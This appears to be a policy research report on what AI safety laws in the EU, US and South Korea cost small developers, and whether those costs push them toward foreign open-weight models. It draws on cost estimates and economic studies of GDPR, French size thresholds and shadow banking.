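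South Korea's AI Basic Act, like the EU's law, sorts AI uses by risk. Sellers must tell users when a product runs on generative AI, and extra duties apply to AI that influences hiring or lending. Safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The government has promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

### Three firms and their duties

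A hypothetical 12-person start-up sells a customer-service chatbot to online shops in Europe, the United States and South Korea, and runs it on a closed model that it rents. In the EU, the start-up is the provider of an AI system because it sells the chatbot under its own name, but the model's maker is responsible for the duties that apply to the model. The start-up must make clear that the chatbot is a machine and ensure that its output carries the required marks. It must also help its staff learn enough about AI to operate the chatbot. The start-up has no obligations under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

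If the same start-up moves to a Chinese open-weight model and fine-tunes it on old customer conversations, its legal position barely changes, because the fine-tuning is far below the one-third line. The marking duty may take more work, though. Text is hard to mark because the usual method subtly biases a model's choice of words as it writes, so whoever runs the model has to do it. Slaughter and May report that Anthropic has built such a watermark into its models worldwide, so a start-up renting one of those gets text that is already marked. A start-up using an open-weight model must install a watermarking tool on its own servers or, if it uses a host's servers, depend on the host. The Commission has excused texts of 200 tokens or fewer, so a chatbot that gives short answers may avoid most of this work.

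The third firm has 40 people and sells software that ranks job applicants. In December 2026 its EU duties are close to those of the chatbot firm. From December 2027 it will have to meet all the EU's high-risk requirements for any new product, whichever model it uses, though model makers differ in how much evidence they supply about their models. It may also be subject to Colorado's law and, for customers in New York, local rules on AI in recruitment.

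| Duty | Chatbot on a closed model | Chatbot on a fine-tuned Chinese model | Hiring software | Does the model matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users it is AI (EU, South Korea) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people interact with it | No |
| Mark generated content (EU) | Yes, often with the maker's tools | Yes, with the firm's or host's tools | Yes, for generated content | Yes, the work differs |
| Document the model (EU) | Maker's duty | Maker's duty, unless the fine-tuning is enormous | Maker's duty | Rarely |
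| High-risk duties (EU, from December 2027) | No | No | Yes | Only for the evidence |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | No | No |

None of these laws reduces a small developer's duties if it chooses a foreign open-weight model. Where the choice of model affects those duties, it mostly adds work for developers using open-weight models, so under the law alone, compliance costs about the same with either kind of model, or slightly more with an open-weight one. Contracts could still make closed models more expensive to use if their makers pass some of their own duties on to customers, for instance by requiring human review of sensitive uses.

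### Reaching a developer with no office in the EU

The AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that make a model available in the EU, including by offering it for download. Providers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there, although makers of exempt open-source models don't. To show compliance, a provider can sign a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list includes no major Chinese model developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu.

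A company can legally stay off the list, but it must then prove compliance some other way. DeepSeek may have begun to do so. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the company published a policy on systemic risk that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU code's safety chapter singles out nearly the same four risks. The overlap suggests some EU influence, though a company might choose the same risks for other reasons.

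Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine model providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when the powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National authorities, which will police most high-risk products, are further behind. By March 2026 only eight member states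 had told the Commission who their contact point was (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

A developer of free, downloadable models may not care about these rules. In the opinion piece *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues that EU law works abroad when a company stands to lose European sales, and that a developer with no European office or revenue has nothing to lose. The precedent is Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition firm that has refused to pay about €100 million in European privacy fines. Cerqueira Da Costa says that 12 per cent of Chinese open models disclose basic information about their training data, although 88 per cent are accessible in the EU. If that is right, many of their makers are ignoring the training-data summary required even for exempt models.

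His argument fits some Chinese developers better than others. He counts Alibaba's Qwen among the models beyond the EU's reach, but Alibaba has plenty of business to lose in Europe. It sells cloud services there and owns the shopping site AliExpress, which the Commission already supervises under a different law. A laboratory that only publishes weights is much harder to reach, and a recall wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

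If the maker doesn't comply, its duties do not normally pass to the small developer that builds on its model. The developer remains responsible for its own product and has to manage without the missing documents. It can report the maker through a channel the AI Office opened for this in 2026. The developer also runs a commercial risk, since the Commission could order the maker to withdraw the model and European hosts might then stop offering it.

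The Commission's guidelines make an exception for models whose makers have clearly excluded the EU market. If another firm puts such a model into a product there anyway, that firm counts as the model's provider. For example, the Chinese company Tencent has released Hunyuan models under a licence that excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. A Berlin start-up that built on one would break the licence and take on the provider's duties, including those for systemic risk if the model were large enough. Using a foreign open-weight model would then make compliance far more expensive for the start-up, if its use of the model were detected.

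### Staying out of scope without breaking the law

Firms can also reduce their duties by restructuring their activities. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use the term "avoision" for conduct that saves a firm money by obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. As an earlier example, they cite seed producers who responded to EU regulation of genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that fell outside the definition.

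A firm can try to escape all or part of the AI Act. To fall outside its scope altogether, the firm might run the AI abroad and have a person there make a decision based on its output, so that only the human decision reaches Europe. To gain an exemption, it might label commercial work as research, or release a model as open source while holding back what others would need to use it. To be placed in a lighter category, it might present a tool for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education.

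Model makers can use distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a larger one. The student may be nearly as capable while staying below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, because, as Slaughter and May point out, the Commission's guidelines don't count the computation spent on the larger model towards the student's total. A small developer could therefore get a strong model, from any country, whose maker had none of the systemic-risk duties.

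Small developers have simpler ways to avoid the rules. A firm that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can take on the provider's duties. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm might therefore steer the system with written instructions instead of fine-tuning it, even if the effect is the same. This gives firms a reason to leave a model unmodified, which they can do as easily with a closed model as with an open-weight one. A seller can also describe its product's purpose narrowly, so that a customer who uses it for hiring becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

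Yew and colleagues offer most of these strategies as hypotheses, since in 2025 they found little documented avoision of the AI Act, and they warn that courts may rule some of them out. The Act's open-source exemption benefits whoever releases the model or system under a free licence, so a start-up doesn't inherit it by building a paid product on open weights. The exemption for open-source systems also never covers high-risk uses or lifts the transparency duties.

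## What does compliance cost a small developer?

Nobody knows from experience what the EU's high-risk duties cost, because the EU has postponed them. Nearly all the quoted figures are forecasts, and the best-known come from a single study. In late 2020 the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, worked with two consultancies to estimate what the AI Act would cost companies. The European Commission, which was then drafting the law, used the study for its own impact assessment.

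The study estimates that meeting the Act's requirements for a single high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop would cost €29,277 a year, or about 17 per cent of the development cost, as Wu and Liu (2023) report in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*. It also estimates the cost of a quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls how it designs, tests and corrects its products. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) reports that an entirely new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and another €71,400 a year to maintain.

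On these figures, a start-up with one high-risk product and no quality system would spend roughly €220,000 to €360,000 in its first year and about €100,000 a year after that. A second product of the same size would add only about €29,000 a year, because one quality system can serve both. CEPS stresses that the numbers rest on many assumptions and could reasonably be higher or lower.

### Who would pay €400,000?

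The study became famous for a figure that isn't in it. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Mueller warned that a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system would face compliance costs of up to €400,000, or about 40 per cent of profits for a business with a turnover of €10 million.

CEPS replied in September 2021 that Mueller had probably just added the highest set-up cost (€330,000) to the yearly upkeep (€71,400), for a total of €401,400. A firm could in principle pay that much, but only if it were a provider, started with no quality system, and had costs at the top of the range. Mueller wrote of firms that "deploy" a high-risk system, but the Act doesn't require deployers to have a quality system.

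The two sides disagreed about how many firms already have a quality system. Commission staff left its cost out of their impact assessment because, they said, most companies that make AI systems already have one and counting it would be "misleading" (ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* reports both positions). They applied similar reasoning to the cost per system. The 17 per cent figure applies to a firm that does nothing the law requires, but most firms already do some of it, such as checking that their product is accurate. For firms that follow standard business procedures, the assessment put the maximum at about €10,000 (European Commission, *Commission Staff Working Document*, 2025). Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500 for some high-risk systems.

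Whether the Commission's assumption is fair depends on the firm. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025), a study by Hacker, Kilian and Costas for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, offers some evidence from 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025. The online bank N26 said that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 per cent with German banking rules, which already require it to manage quality. Empion, a recruitment-software company, said that documentation had always been part of its engineering. A seven-person start-up selling its first hiring tool probably has neither a bank's procedures nor anyone to write them, so the Commission's assumption is weakest for small developers. CEPS accepted that the cost of a quality system was relevant for small firms. But the final Act allows firms with fewer than ten staff a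 simplified quality system, which ought to cost less than the 2021 figures.

Mueller and CEPS also disagreed about how much AI the Act would treat as high-risk. Mueller's €31 billion appears to come from applying the 17 per cent to all AI spending in the EU. CEPS assumed that only 10 per cent of systems would bear the cost, and the Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent. Using CEPS's 10 per cent reduces the €31 billion to about €3 billion. Mueller also counted whole sectors, such as education and finance, as high-risk, but the Act covers only particular uses within them, such as software that grades students or decides who gets a place.

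Later evidence suggests that the official range for the share of AI systems that are high-risk is too low for start-ups. In a survey of more than 100 European AI start-ups, summarised in Whittaker's *EU AI Act*, at least a third of the systems might count as high-risk. *Risky Business Safe Bets*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, also found more high-risk start-ups than people commonly assume. The share affects the total cost to the economy and the number of firms that could have a reason to switch models, but not what a firm with a high-risk product pays.

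About half of the start-ups in Whittaker's survey expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000, and 19 per cent expected to pay more. That range is roughly the official one, and the firms were guessing about a law that wasn't yet in force, so their answers are less independent than they look. In response to the law, 16 per cent said they would consider drastic steps such as giving up AI development.

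In 2025, Yew and colleagues still cited the disputed figures of €400,000 and 17 per cent to explain why firms might look for ways around the Act, and wrongly presented them as two measures of the same cost. The 17 per cent corresponds to €29,277 a year, which is less than half the upkeep of a quality system, so it can't include the cost of that system.

### The PerceptIn figures

Two of the most quoted figures in the American debate come from the paper by Weiyue Wu and Shaoshan Liu, who were respectively chief operating officer and chief executive of PerceptIn. The start-up, founded in 2016, offered small self-driving vehicles to customers in the United States, Europe and Asia. Wu and Liu reported that complying with regulations had cost the company $344,000 per deployment on average, compared with about $150,000 for research and development.

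The paper gives three examples of these costs. In China, which had no testing standards for such vehicles, PerceptIn had to design its own tests and spent $25,000 a month on them, or $300,000 a year. In a European city, officials asked for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios, and every answer led to more questions. The company had budgeted 20 working days and $10,000 for the process, but it took 400 days and $200,000. In Japan, it spent two years and $500,000 on preparation, including a marketing campaign meant to win the government's confidence. These three projects average $333,000, so the published average probably includes them and few others.

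Unlike the 2021 estimates, these are amounts a company says it spent. But it spent the money on getting permission to run driverless vehicles in public places, and a firm that builds a calendar assistant on a language model doesn't need a test site or a transport ministry permit. Wu and Liu also blame missing and inconsistent rules more than strict ones. They want a single global standard and a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

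The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) compares PerceptIn's $344,000 with a budget of $10,000 and uses the case as evidence about American rules. Eric Tanenblatt, who co-wrote it, heads public policy and regulation at the law firm Dentons. None of the three examples in Wu and Liu's paper is American, and the paper came out before Colorado passed its AI act in 2024. The two figures also aren't comparable, because the $10,000 was the budget for the European pilot, which ended up costing $200,000, while the $344,000 is the average for all projects.

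The commentary adds that PerceptIn went out of business two months before the commentary was published, which would be late 2025. No independent report of a closure has surfaced. *Dr. Shaoshan Liu*, a profile from AIRS, the Shenzhen research institute where Liu now works, mentions his time as PerceptIn's chief executive but not what happened to the company. The firm may well have closed, but nothing published shows that compliance costs were the cause, and self-driving start-ups can run out of money for many other reasons.

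Fortune also cites Harvard Kennedy School researchers who found that a 200 per cent rise in fixed compliance costs cuts a start-up's operating margin from 13 per cent to minus 7 per cent. These figures come from the same paper by Wu and Liu. Fortune probably describes them as Kennedy School researchers because they published a shorter version, *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, in the Kennedy School Review, a student journal at Harvard, where Liu had earned a master's degree.

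The fall in margin is a spreadsheet exercise in which Wu and Liu chose every input:

| | Start-up, before | Start-up, after | "Tech giant", before | "Tech giant", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $20,000,000 | $20,000,000 |
| Gross profit (40%) | $800,000 | $800,000 | $8,000,000 | $8,000,000 |
| Fixed compliance cost | $200,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
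| Variable compliance cost (5%) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Other expenses | $240,000 | $240,000 | $2,400,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Operating income | $260,000 | −$140,000 | $4,400,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Operating margin | 13% | −7% | 22% | 20% |

The paper assumes that the start-up initially spends 15 per cent of its revenue on compliance and that its fixed cost then triples, but it ties neither assumption to a particular law. The "tech giant" has revenue of $20 million, which would make it a medium-sized firm in the EU. Using the CEPS figures makes the exercise more useful. A start-up earning €260,000 a year could pay €71,400 to maintain a quality system and stay profitable, but setting one up could wipe out most or all of a year's profit.

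A third number in the commentary, a 17 per cent overhead attributed to "industry estimates", matches the upper bound that CEPS calculated for high-risk systems under the EU's draft law.

### California's official estimates

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025), of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reviews the cost estimates California commissioned for new rules under its privacy law. One rule requires some businesses to assess the risks of how they use personal data. Economists estimated that this would take 120 hours in the first year at an average wage of $56.40, or $6,768 per business. Complying with another, which lets consumers opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, would take programmers 240 to 360 hours at $91.14, or $21,874 to $32,810. A firm subject to both rules would pay about $29,000 to $40,000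 in the first year. The economists expected later years to cost 15 to 30 per cent as much, or about $4,000 to $12,000 a year.

Rinehart thinks the official estimates are too low. Many small firms would have to hire consultants at about $148 an hour, which alone raises the cost of the risk assessment to $17,760. He also asked three chatbots how long the risk assessment would take. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours, while ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. This is weak evidence, because the chatbots had no more access to real compliance records than the economists did. Rinehart also cites a 2018 review by Congress's audit office, which found one government paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

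Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, puts the cost for a small Californian business at nearly $16,000 a year, but this total includes general privacy and cybersecurity rules, so the AI part must be smaller. In the survey that Crenshaw cites, a third of small business owners said that rules like those in Colorado and California would make them scale down their use of AI, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all, but neither response is a shift to unvetted open-weight models.

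### What it costs to train a model under the rules

Compliance seems to take a much smaller share of spending at companies that train large models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put it at 1.34 per cent of the investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, or about €820,000, and 0.07 per cent at 10²⁶ FLOP, or about €1.4 million. Smaller developers pay a larger share because compliance costs rise by only about 70 per cent when computation rises a hundredfold. The Future Society is a non-profit that was arguing for stricter rules.

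The estimate includes a flat €360,000 for documentation and a quality system, a figure The Future Society took largely from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. Internal testing adds €362,500 for the smaller model, the cost of five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries. Outside testing adds €101,162, based on expert opinion and prices in other regulated industries. The Future Society assumed that both kinds of testing cost more for larger models. It also used the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, which was stricter for models of this size than the law the EU adopted.

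The percentages look small partly because The Future Society assumed that every developer buys its own chips and spends €41 million a year on staff, a figure derived from OpenAI's accounts. A company that trained a 10²⁴ FLOP model with a €4 million payroll would spend about 3.5 per cent of its investment on compliance, and more if it rented its chips. That share is still modest, and a small developer that builds on such a model bears compliance costs only through the model's price.

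### What firms say they have spent

In November 2025 the European Commission wrote that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the AI Act costs businesses, because most of the Act did not yet apply. To get some data, it surveyed companies that had promised to follow some of the rules early, and received 44 responses. Nearly half came from firms with more than 750 staff and about a quarter from firms with fewer than ten.

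The most concrete answers concern the duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they work with, which already applied to everyone. Just over half of respondents said this duty had caused them extra costs. Asked how much, 36 per cent put the cost at up to €10,000 a year, 17 per cent at €10,000 to €50,000, and 11 per cent at more than that. The rest gave no figure. The Commission thought large companies had raised these figures, and estimated an average cost of up to €1,000 per company.

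The Commission estimates that its amendments would save €297 million to €433 million a year. Replacing the training duty accounts for €223 million of this, which is that €1,000 multiplied by the 222,750 European companies with ten or more staff that use AI. Between half and three quarters of the estimated savings therefore depends on one rough average.

Most of the remainder, €68 million to €204 million, comes from delaying the high-risk duties until technical standards are ready. The Commission reasoned that complying without standards would cost 34 per cent more. The survey answers give exactly 34 per cent if the 40 per cent of firms that named no figure are counted as expecting no increase, and about 57 per cent if those firms are left out. The estimate has less on what a single small firm would save. Lighter paperwork would save a small mid-cap about €2,000 per high-risk system, and not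 having to register an exempt system would save €100.

In *From Obligation to Specification*, a July 2026 study of how software teams turn the AI Act into technical requirements, 47 per cent of the 15 respondents spent less than ten hours a month on obligations such as the AI Act and the EU's data-protection law. At the €40 an hour that the Commission uses for such work, their time cost less than €4,800 a year each. Most respondents expected the effort to grow once the whole Act applies. In a February 2026 survey by the trade group ACT, cited in TechRound's *Experts Comment*, 58 per cent of British and EU developers said regulation had delayed a launch. Average losses were between €94,000 and €322,000 a year per firm. These losses are lost business, which a firm can suffer because of legal uncertainty without spending anything on compliance.

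We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that used accounts or time sheets to measure what small developers spent on complying with AI safety rules. The closest we have to a record of the work is Hacker and colleagues' interviews. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a medical-software firm, had worked with one of its machine-learning developers for about a year and a half to turn the Act into company procedures. The founder of Zana, another health start-up, said that health start-ups have to hire a regulatory officer on their first day, alongside their chief technologist. Empion's head of research called compliance "virtually impossible" for smaller companies, although she had described Empion's own requirements as feasible.

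### How much of the bill depends on the model?

None of the estimates gives separate figures for closed and open-weight models, so one can only guess at the difference in cost. A quality management system covers how the firm works, so it should cost about the same with either. The remaining cost is the one for each system, €29,277 a year in the 2021 study, and only part of that concerns the underlying model. Even if a start-up could save the whole sum by moving to a foreign open-weight model, it might earn less per unit. At 40 cents less, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the move would pay only below about 73,000 units a year.

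The interviews suggest that compliance may instead be harder with open models. A small legal-technology firm told Hacker and colleagues that it has no real insight into how open-source models were trained, which makes compliance "extremely difficult" in high-risk uses. They call this the open-source paradox, because the same models are an important source of innovation. This is one firm's account, and it concerns open models in general, not Chinese ones. Closed models don't fully solve the problem either. The forklift maker Jungheinrich pointed out that a model's provider can't supply all the information a customer needs, because it doesn't know how the customer will use the model.

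Customers add to the pressure. Interviewees described tenders that demand compliance with every present and future law, and buyers who prefer large suppliers such as Microsoft and Adobe because they assume those suppliers comply. A small firm can reassure such buyers more easily with a well-documented model. Some firms avoid high-risk products or put off complying until somebody enforces the rules, so they have less reason to change models.

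The table gives the estimates by type of firm. Hardly any of these costs grow with the number of customers, which supports the first link in the claim. They grow with the number of products, staff or deployments, so "variable part" here means any cost that rises with one of those.

| Firm | Fixed part | Variable part | Basis | Does the cost change with the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU chatbot seller on a closed model | User notices, no estimate | Staff training, up to about €1,000 a year on average | Assumed | A little; the maker may supply the marking of text |
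| EU chatbot seller running an open-weight model | User notices and a marking tool, no estimate | Staff training, as above | Assumed | A little; the firm or its host has to do the marking |
| EU hiring-tool seller with no quality system | €193,000–€330,000 once, then €71,400 a year | €29,277 a year per system | Assumed, from the 2021 draft law | Only for evidence about the model, probably dearer with an open-weight one |
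| EU high-risk seller with standard procedures in place | Little extra | About €10,000 per system, plus €3,000–€7,500 for some | Assumed, from the 2021 draft law | As above |
| Californian firm making automated decisions | $29,000–$40,000 in year one, $4,000–$12,000 a year later | None estimated | Assumed | No |
| Developer training a model with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP | €360,000 | Testing, €460,000 to €1.05 million depending on size | Assumed, from a 2023 draft | It makes its own model |
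| Self-driving vehicle firm (PerceptIn) | Not separated | $344,000 per deployment | Reported by the firm | No |

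## What have fixed regulatory costs done to small firms in other industries?

Nobody has measured what AI safety rules cost small developers, but economists have measured the cost of many other rules, often using records on tens of thousands of firms. Most of this work is about who bears the cost. A smaller part tracks how business moves to suppliers the rule doesn't cover, which is much closer to what people fear will happen with open-weight models.

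### Are small firms hit hardest?

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated the share of payroll that American employers spend on complying with government rules of every kind. They scored 19,636 tasks from a government database of occupations by how closely each task relates to regulation, then combined the scores with a survey of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. If a firm pays ten people $100,000 each, and one of them spends a fifth of their time on regulatory tasks, the firm's compliance share is $20,000 out of $1 million, or 2 per cent.

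The average firm spent 1.34 per cent of its payroll on compliance by the narrowest definition and 3.33 per cent by a broad one that includes tax. The share was lowest in the smallest firms, rose until a firm had about 500 employees, and then fell. At the peak it was 47 per cent higher than in the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than in the largest, so the share was roughly a quarter higher in the largest firms than in the smallest. The pattern held among firms in the same industry and state, and within the same firm over time. It also appeared in 14 million job advertisements, where mid-sized firms asked for more regulatory skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation. Trebbi and colleagues kept both figures when the *Review of Financial Studies* published the article in April 2026.

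Fixed costs appear in these data mainly among firms larger than the size at which the compliance burden peaks. Large firms hand compliance to specialists, who do it more cheaply, and a firm must be large enough to keep a specialist busy. Below the peak, exemptions for small firms outweigh the fixed costs. The study found no evidence that inspectors' leniency toward small firms contributed.

This is evidence against the assumption that a seven-person start-up must carry the heaviest load, but it isn't conclusive. The measure leaves out work that firms buy from outside lawyers and consultants. In surveys, that work averages 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing, but a start-up with no legal staff may buy in nearly all of its compliance work. The measure also leaves out the one-off cost of learning the rules, and firms that never opened because of them.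 Trebbi and colleagues cite older studies that suggest small firms bear a heavier burden. One from 1995 found that the smallest firms' paperwork and tax costs, measured against turnover, were about twice those of the largest, and another found that American drug regulation hurt small firms badly. The measure also averages across every rule in the economy, so a particular rule with no exemption for small firms could still be much harder on them.

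France offers a sharper test because firms take on several new duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a staff committee with a budget, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched the tax records of French firms to their patents. The share of firms that patent normally rises with size, but it dips sharply just below 50 employees, where the coming duties give firms a reason not to grow.

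Firms of 48 employees might differ from firms of 55 in other ways, so they also looked at what happened when demand grew in a firm's export markets for reasons outside its control. Firms usually responded by patenting more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. In a model fitted to these patterns, the duties act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent (5.4 per cent in an earlier version of the paper). That would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. The loss of innovation was confined to incremental inventions.

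Little of this cost is fixed. Aghion and colleagues explain in their online appendix that a fixed cost would cause firms to bunch just below 50 employees but would barely change the number of very large firms, which could spread it thinly. The tax records instead show fewer firms than expected at every size above the threshold. They cite an estimate that the fixed part is less than one worker's wage. The French case is therefore good evidence that a threshold can stop firms growing, but we can learn little from it about what an €80,000 quality system does to a firm of seven.

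Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, doubt that the cost is so high. The spike at 49 employees appears in tax returns, where employers state their own headcount. It vanishes when they rebuild each firm's size from social security records, which employers can't easily manipulate. They conclude that many firms kept growing but reported fewer employees than they had, because false reporting carried no real penalty. Whether a firm had a staff committee depended on its declared size, not its true size. Aghion and colleagues reply that the hours data behind the rebuilt sizes are poor, with up to 18 per cent of values estimated, and that their own results rely mostly on firms well away from the threshold. This protects their estimate to some extent, but the under-reporting is hard to explain away. The letter-drafting start-up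 in the earlier example had the same option of breaking the rule.

### What Europe's data-protection law did

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in the EU on 25 May 2018, is probably the best precedent for the AI Act. It applies to anyone who handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based, and the maximum fine is 4 per cent of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

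*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses billing records from one of the largest cloud-computing companies to compare firms that operated only in the EU with firms that operated only in the United States. It covers about 37,000 firms, matched by industry and by how much cloud computing they used before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The two groups had followed the same trend until then. Two years later, the EU firms stored 26 per cent less data than the American ones and did 15 per cent less computing.

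To express that cutback as a cost, they estimated how firms combine data and computing, then calculated what rise in the price of data would have produced it. The rise was 22 per cent on average and 28 per cent for software firms, and here smaller firms did face larger increases. Total production costs rose far less, by about 0.6 per cent for software firms and under 0.2 per cent in services and manufacturing, because storing data is a small part of what most firms spend. The estimates leave out multinationals and cover only costs that grow with the amount of data. They therefore exclude fixed costs such as a data protection officer's salary, which are the kind at issue in the argument about AI.

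Much larger effects appear where firms are tiny and earn very little per product. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number on offer fell by almost a million, or about a third, between late 2017 and the end of 2018. The rate of new app releases fell by 47 per cent.

The apps that left had few users, so their loss probably did the public less harm than the loss of apps that were never released. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the law seems to have discouraged good and bad ideas almost equally. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, a higher cost would discourage only those that would fail. In the study's model of the app market, consumers eventually lose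 about a third of the benefit they get from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

How much of this the GDPR caused is less certain than the cloud result. The law covers apps from anywhere, so there was no unaffected group to compare with, and the estimate relies on comparing the market before and after the law took effect. New apps also became rarer in Apple's store, so a change in Google's policy is an unlikely explanation, but the estimate can't separate the GDPR's effect from anything else that affected both stores in 2018. Entry had begun to fall before the law took effect, which Janßen and colleagues attribute to developers anticipating it. Their survey of 650 German app developers gives some support: one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app they had already built.

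Nobody in either study escaped the law by changing supplier. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines a case where firms chose between suppliers. Websites use outside technology vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or play videos, and those vendors usually receive personal data. Through 2018, Johnson and colleagues, appearing to be a user in France, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites with a tool that recorded which vendors each site contacted.

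A week after the law took effect, the sites had 15 per cent fewer ties to vendors. They cut advertising vendors most, by 24 per cent, and tended to keep large vendors. Concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. The sites themselves preferred the large vendors, perhaps because they had better products or seemed legally safer. Users' consent choices don't explain the rise, since concentration did not depend on whether a site asked for consent.

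If small AI developers behaved like these websites, a rule that made them answerable for their product would push them towards OpenAI or Google and away from a laboratory in Hangzhou that publishes a short technical note. Some of the European firms that Hacker and colleagues interviewed had seen their own customers do the same. The comparison isn't perfect, because the websites' problem was handing data to outsiders. A firm worried about that could also run an open-weight model on its own servers, which would make the open-weight model the cautious choice.

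By the end of 2018 the number of ties and the level of concentration had returned to their starting levels, except in advertising, where ties were still 6 per cent lower. Vendor use had been growing for years before the law, so the law may still have held it down, but without an unaffected group of websites nobody can say by how much. The lack of enforcement probably helped the rebound, as French regulators issued the first fines for these practices only in December 2020. Oddly, sites with a small but positive share of European visitors cut more vendors than sites with many. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the fine is a share of global revenue, even if hardly any of that revenue comes from Europe.

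### When business moves to suppliers outside the rule

After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators tightened the rules for banks. Shadow banks, which lend money but take no deposits, escaped most of these rules. Their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much of that growth the rules caused.

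One study examined four changes that increased the burden on banks: higher capital requirements (the share of their lending that banks must fund with their owners' money), tougher treatment of the right to collect payments on mortgages, a wave of lawsuits over past lending, and the closure of a lenient supervisor whose banks passed to a stricter one. These changes affected some local markets more than others, depending on which banks operated there. The study compared heavily and lightly affected markets over the same years. Banks pulled back more where the burden had grown more, and shadow banks partly filled the gap.

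In a model of the whole mortgage market, regulation accounted for roughly 60 per cent of shadow banks' growth and better technology for roughly 30 per cent. An earlier version of the study, from 2017, attributed up to 55 per cent to regulation and 35 per cent to technology, according to Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’*. The local comparisons are stronger evidence than either pair of figures, because these estimates depend on how the model represents lenders and borrowers.

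If the shadow banks' share had risen from exactly 25 to 50 per cent, regulation would account for 60 per cent of that rise, or 15 percentage points. The banks began with 75 per cent of the market, so the rules would have moved a fifth of their customers to shadow banks. That is a large share, but by the formula for how much switching cancels out a rule's benefit, such a rule still reduces risk overall as long as each customer who moves adds less than four times the risk that the rule removes for each customer who stays.

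In later work, Buchak and colleagues found that events in the market where lenders resell their loans, such as the Federal Reserve's purchases of mortgages, had much larger effects on lending than changes in capital requirements. That result is about the amount of lending and who benefits from it, so it doesn't overturn the earlier split, but it is a reason not to attribute every shift between lenders to rules. In a 2019 lecture, Seru, one of the four economists, argued that assessing a banking rule requires analysing its effects on banks and shadow banks together. A regulator who judged an AI rule only by how the makers of closed models respond would make the mistake he describes.

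Capital requirements and the costs of lawsuits over bad loans both grow with the amount a bank lends, so the rules affected big banks as well as small ones. The shift in mortgage lending therefore didn't begin with small firms struggling to pay a fixed cost. It supports the idea that business moves when rules add a cost to every sale, like the identity check in the earlier example.

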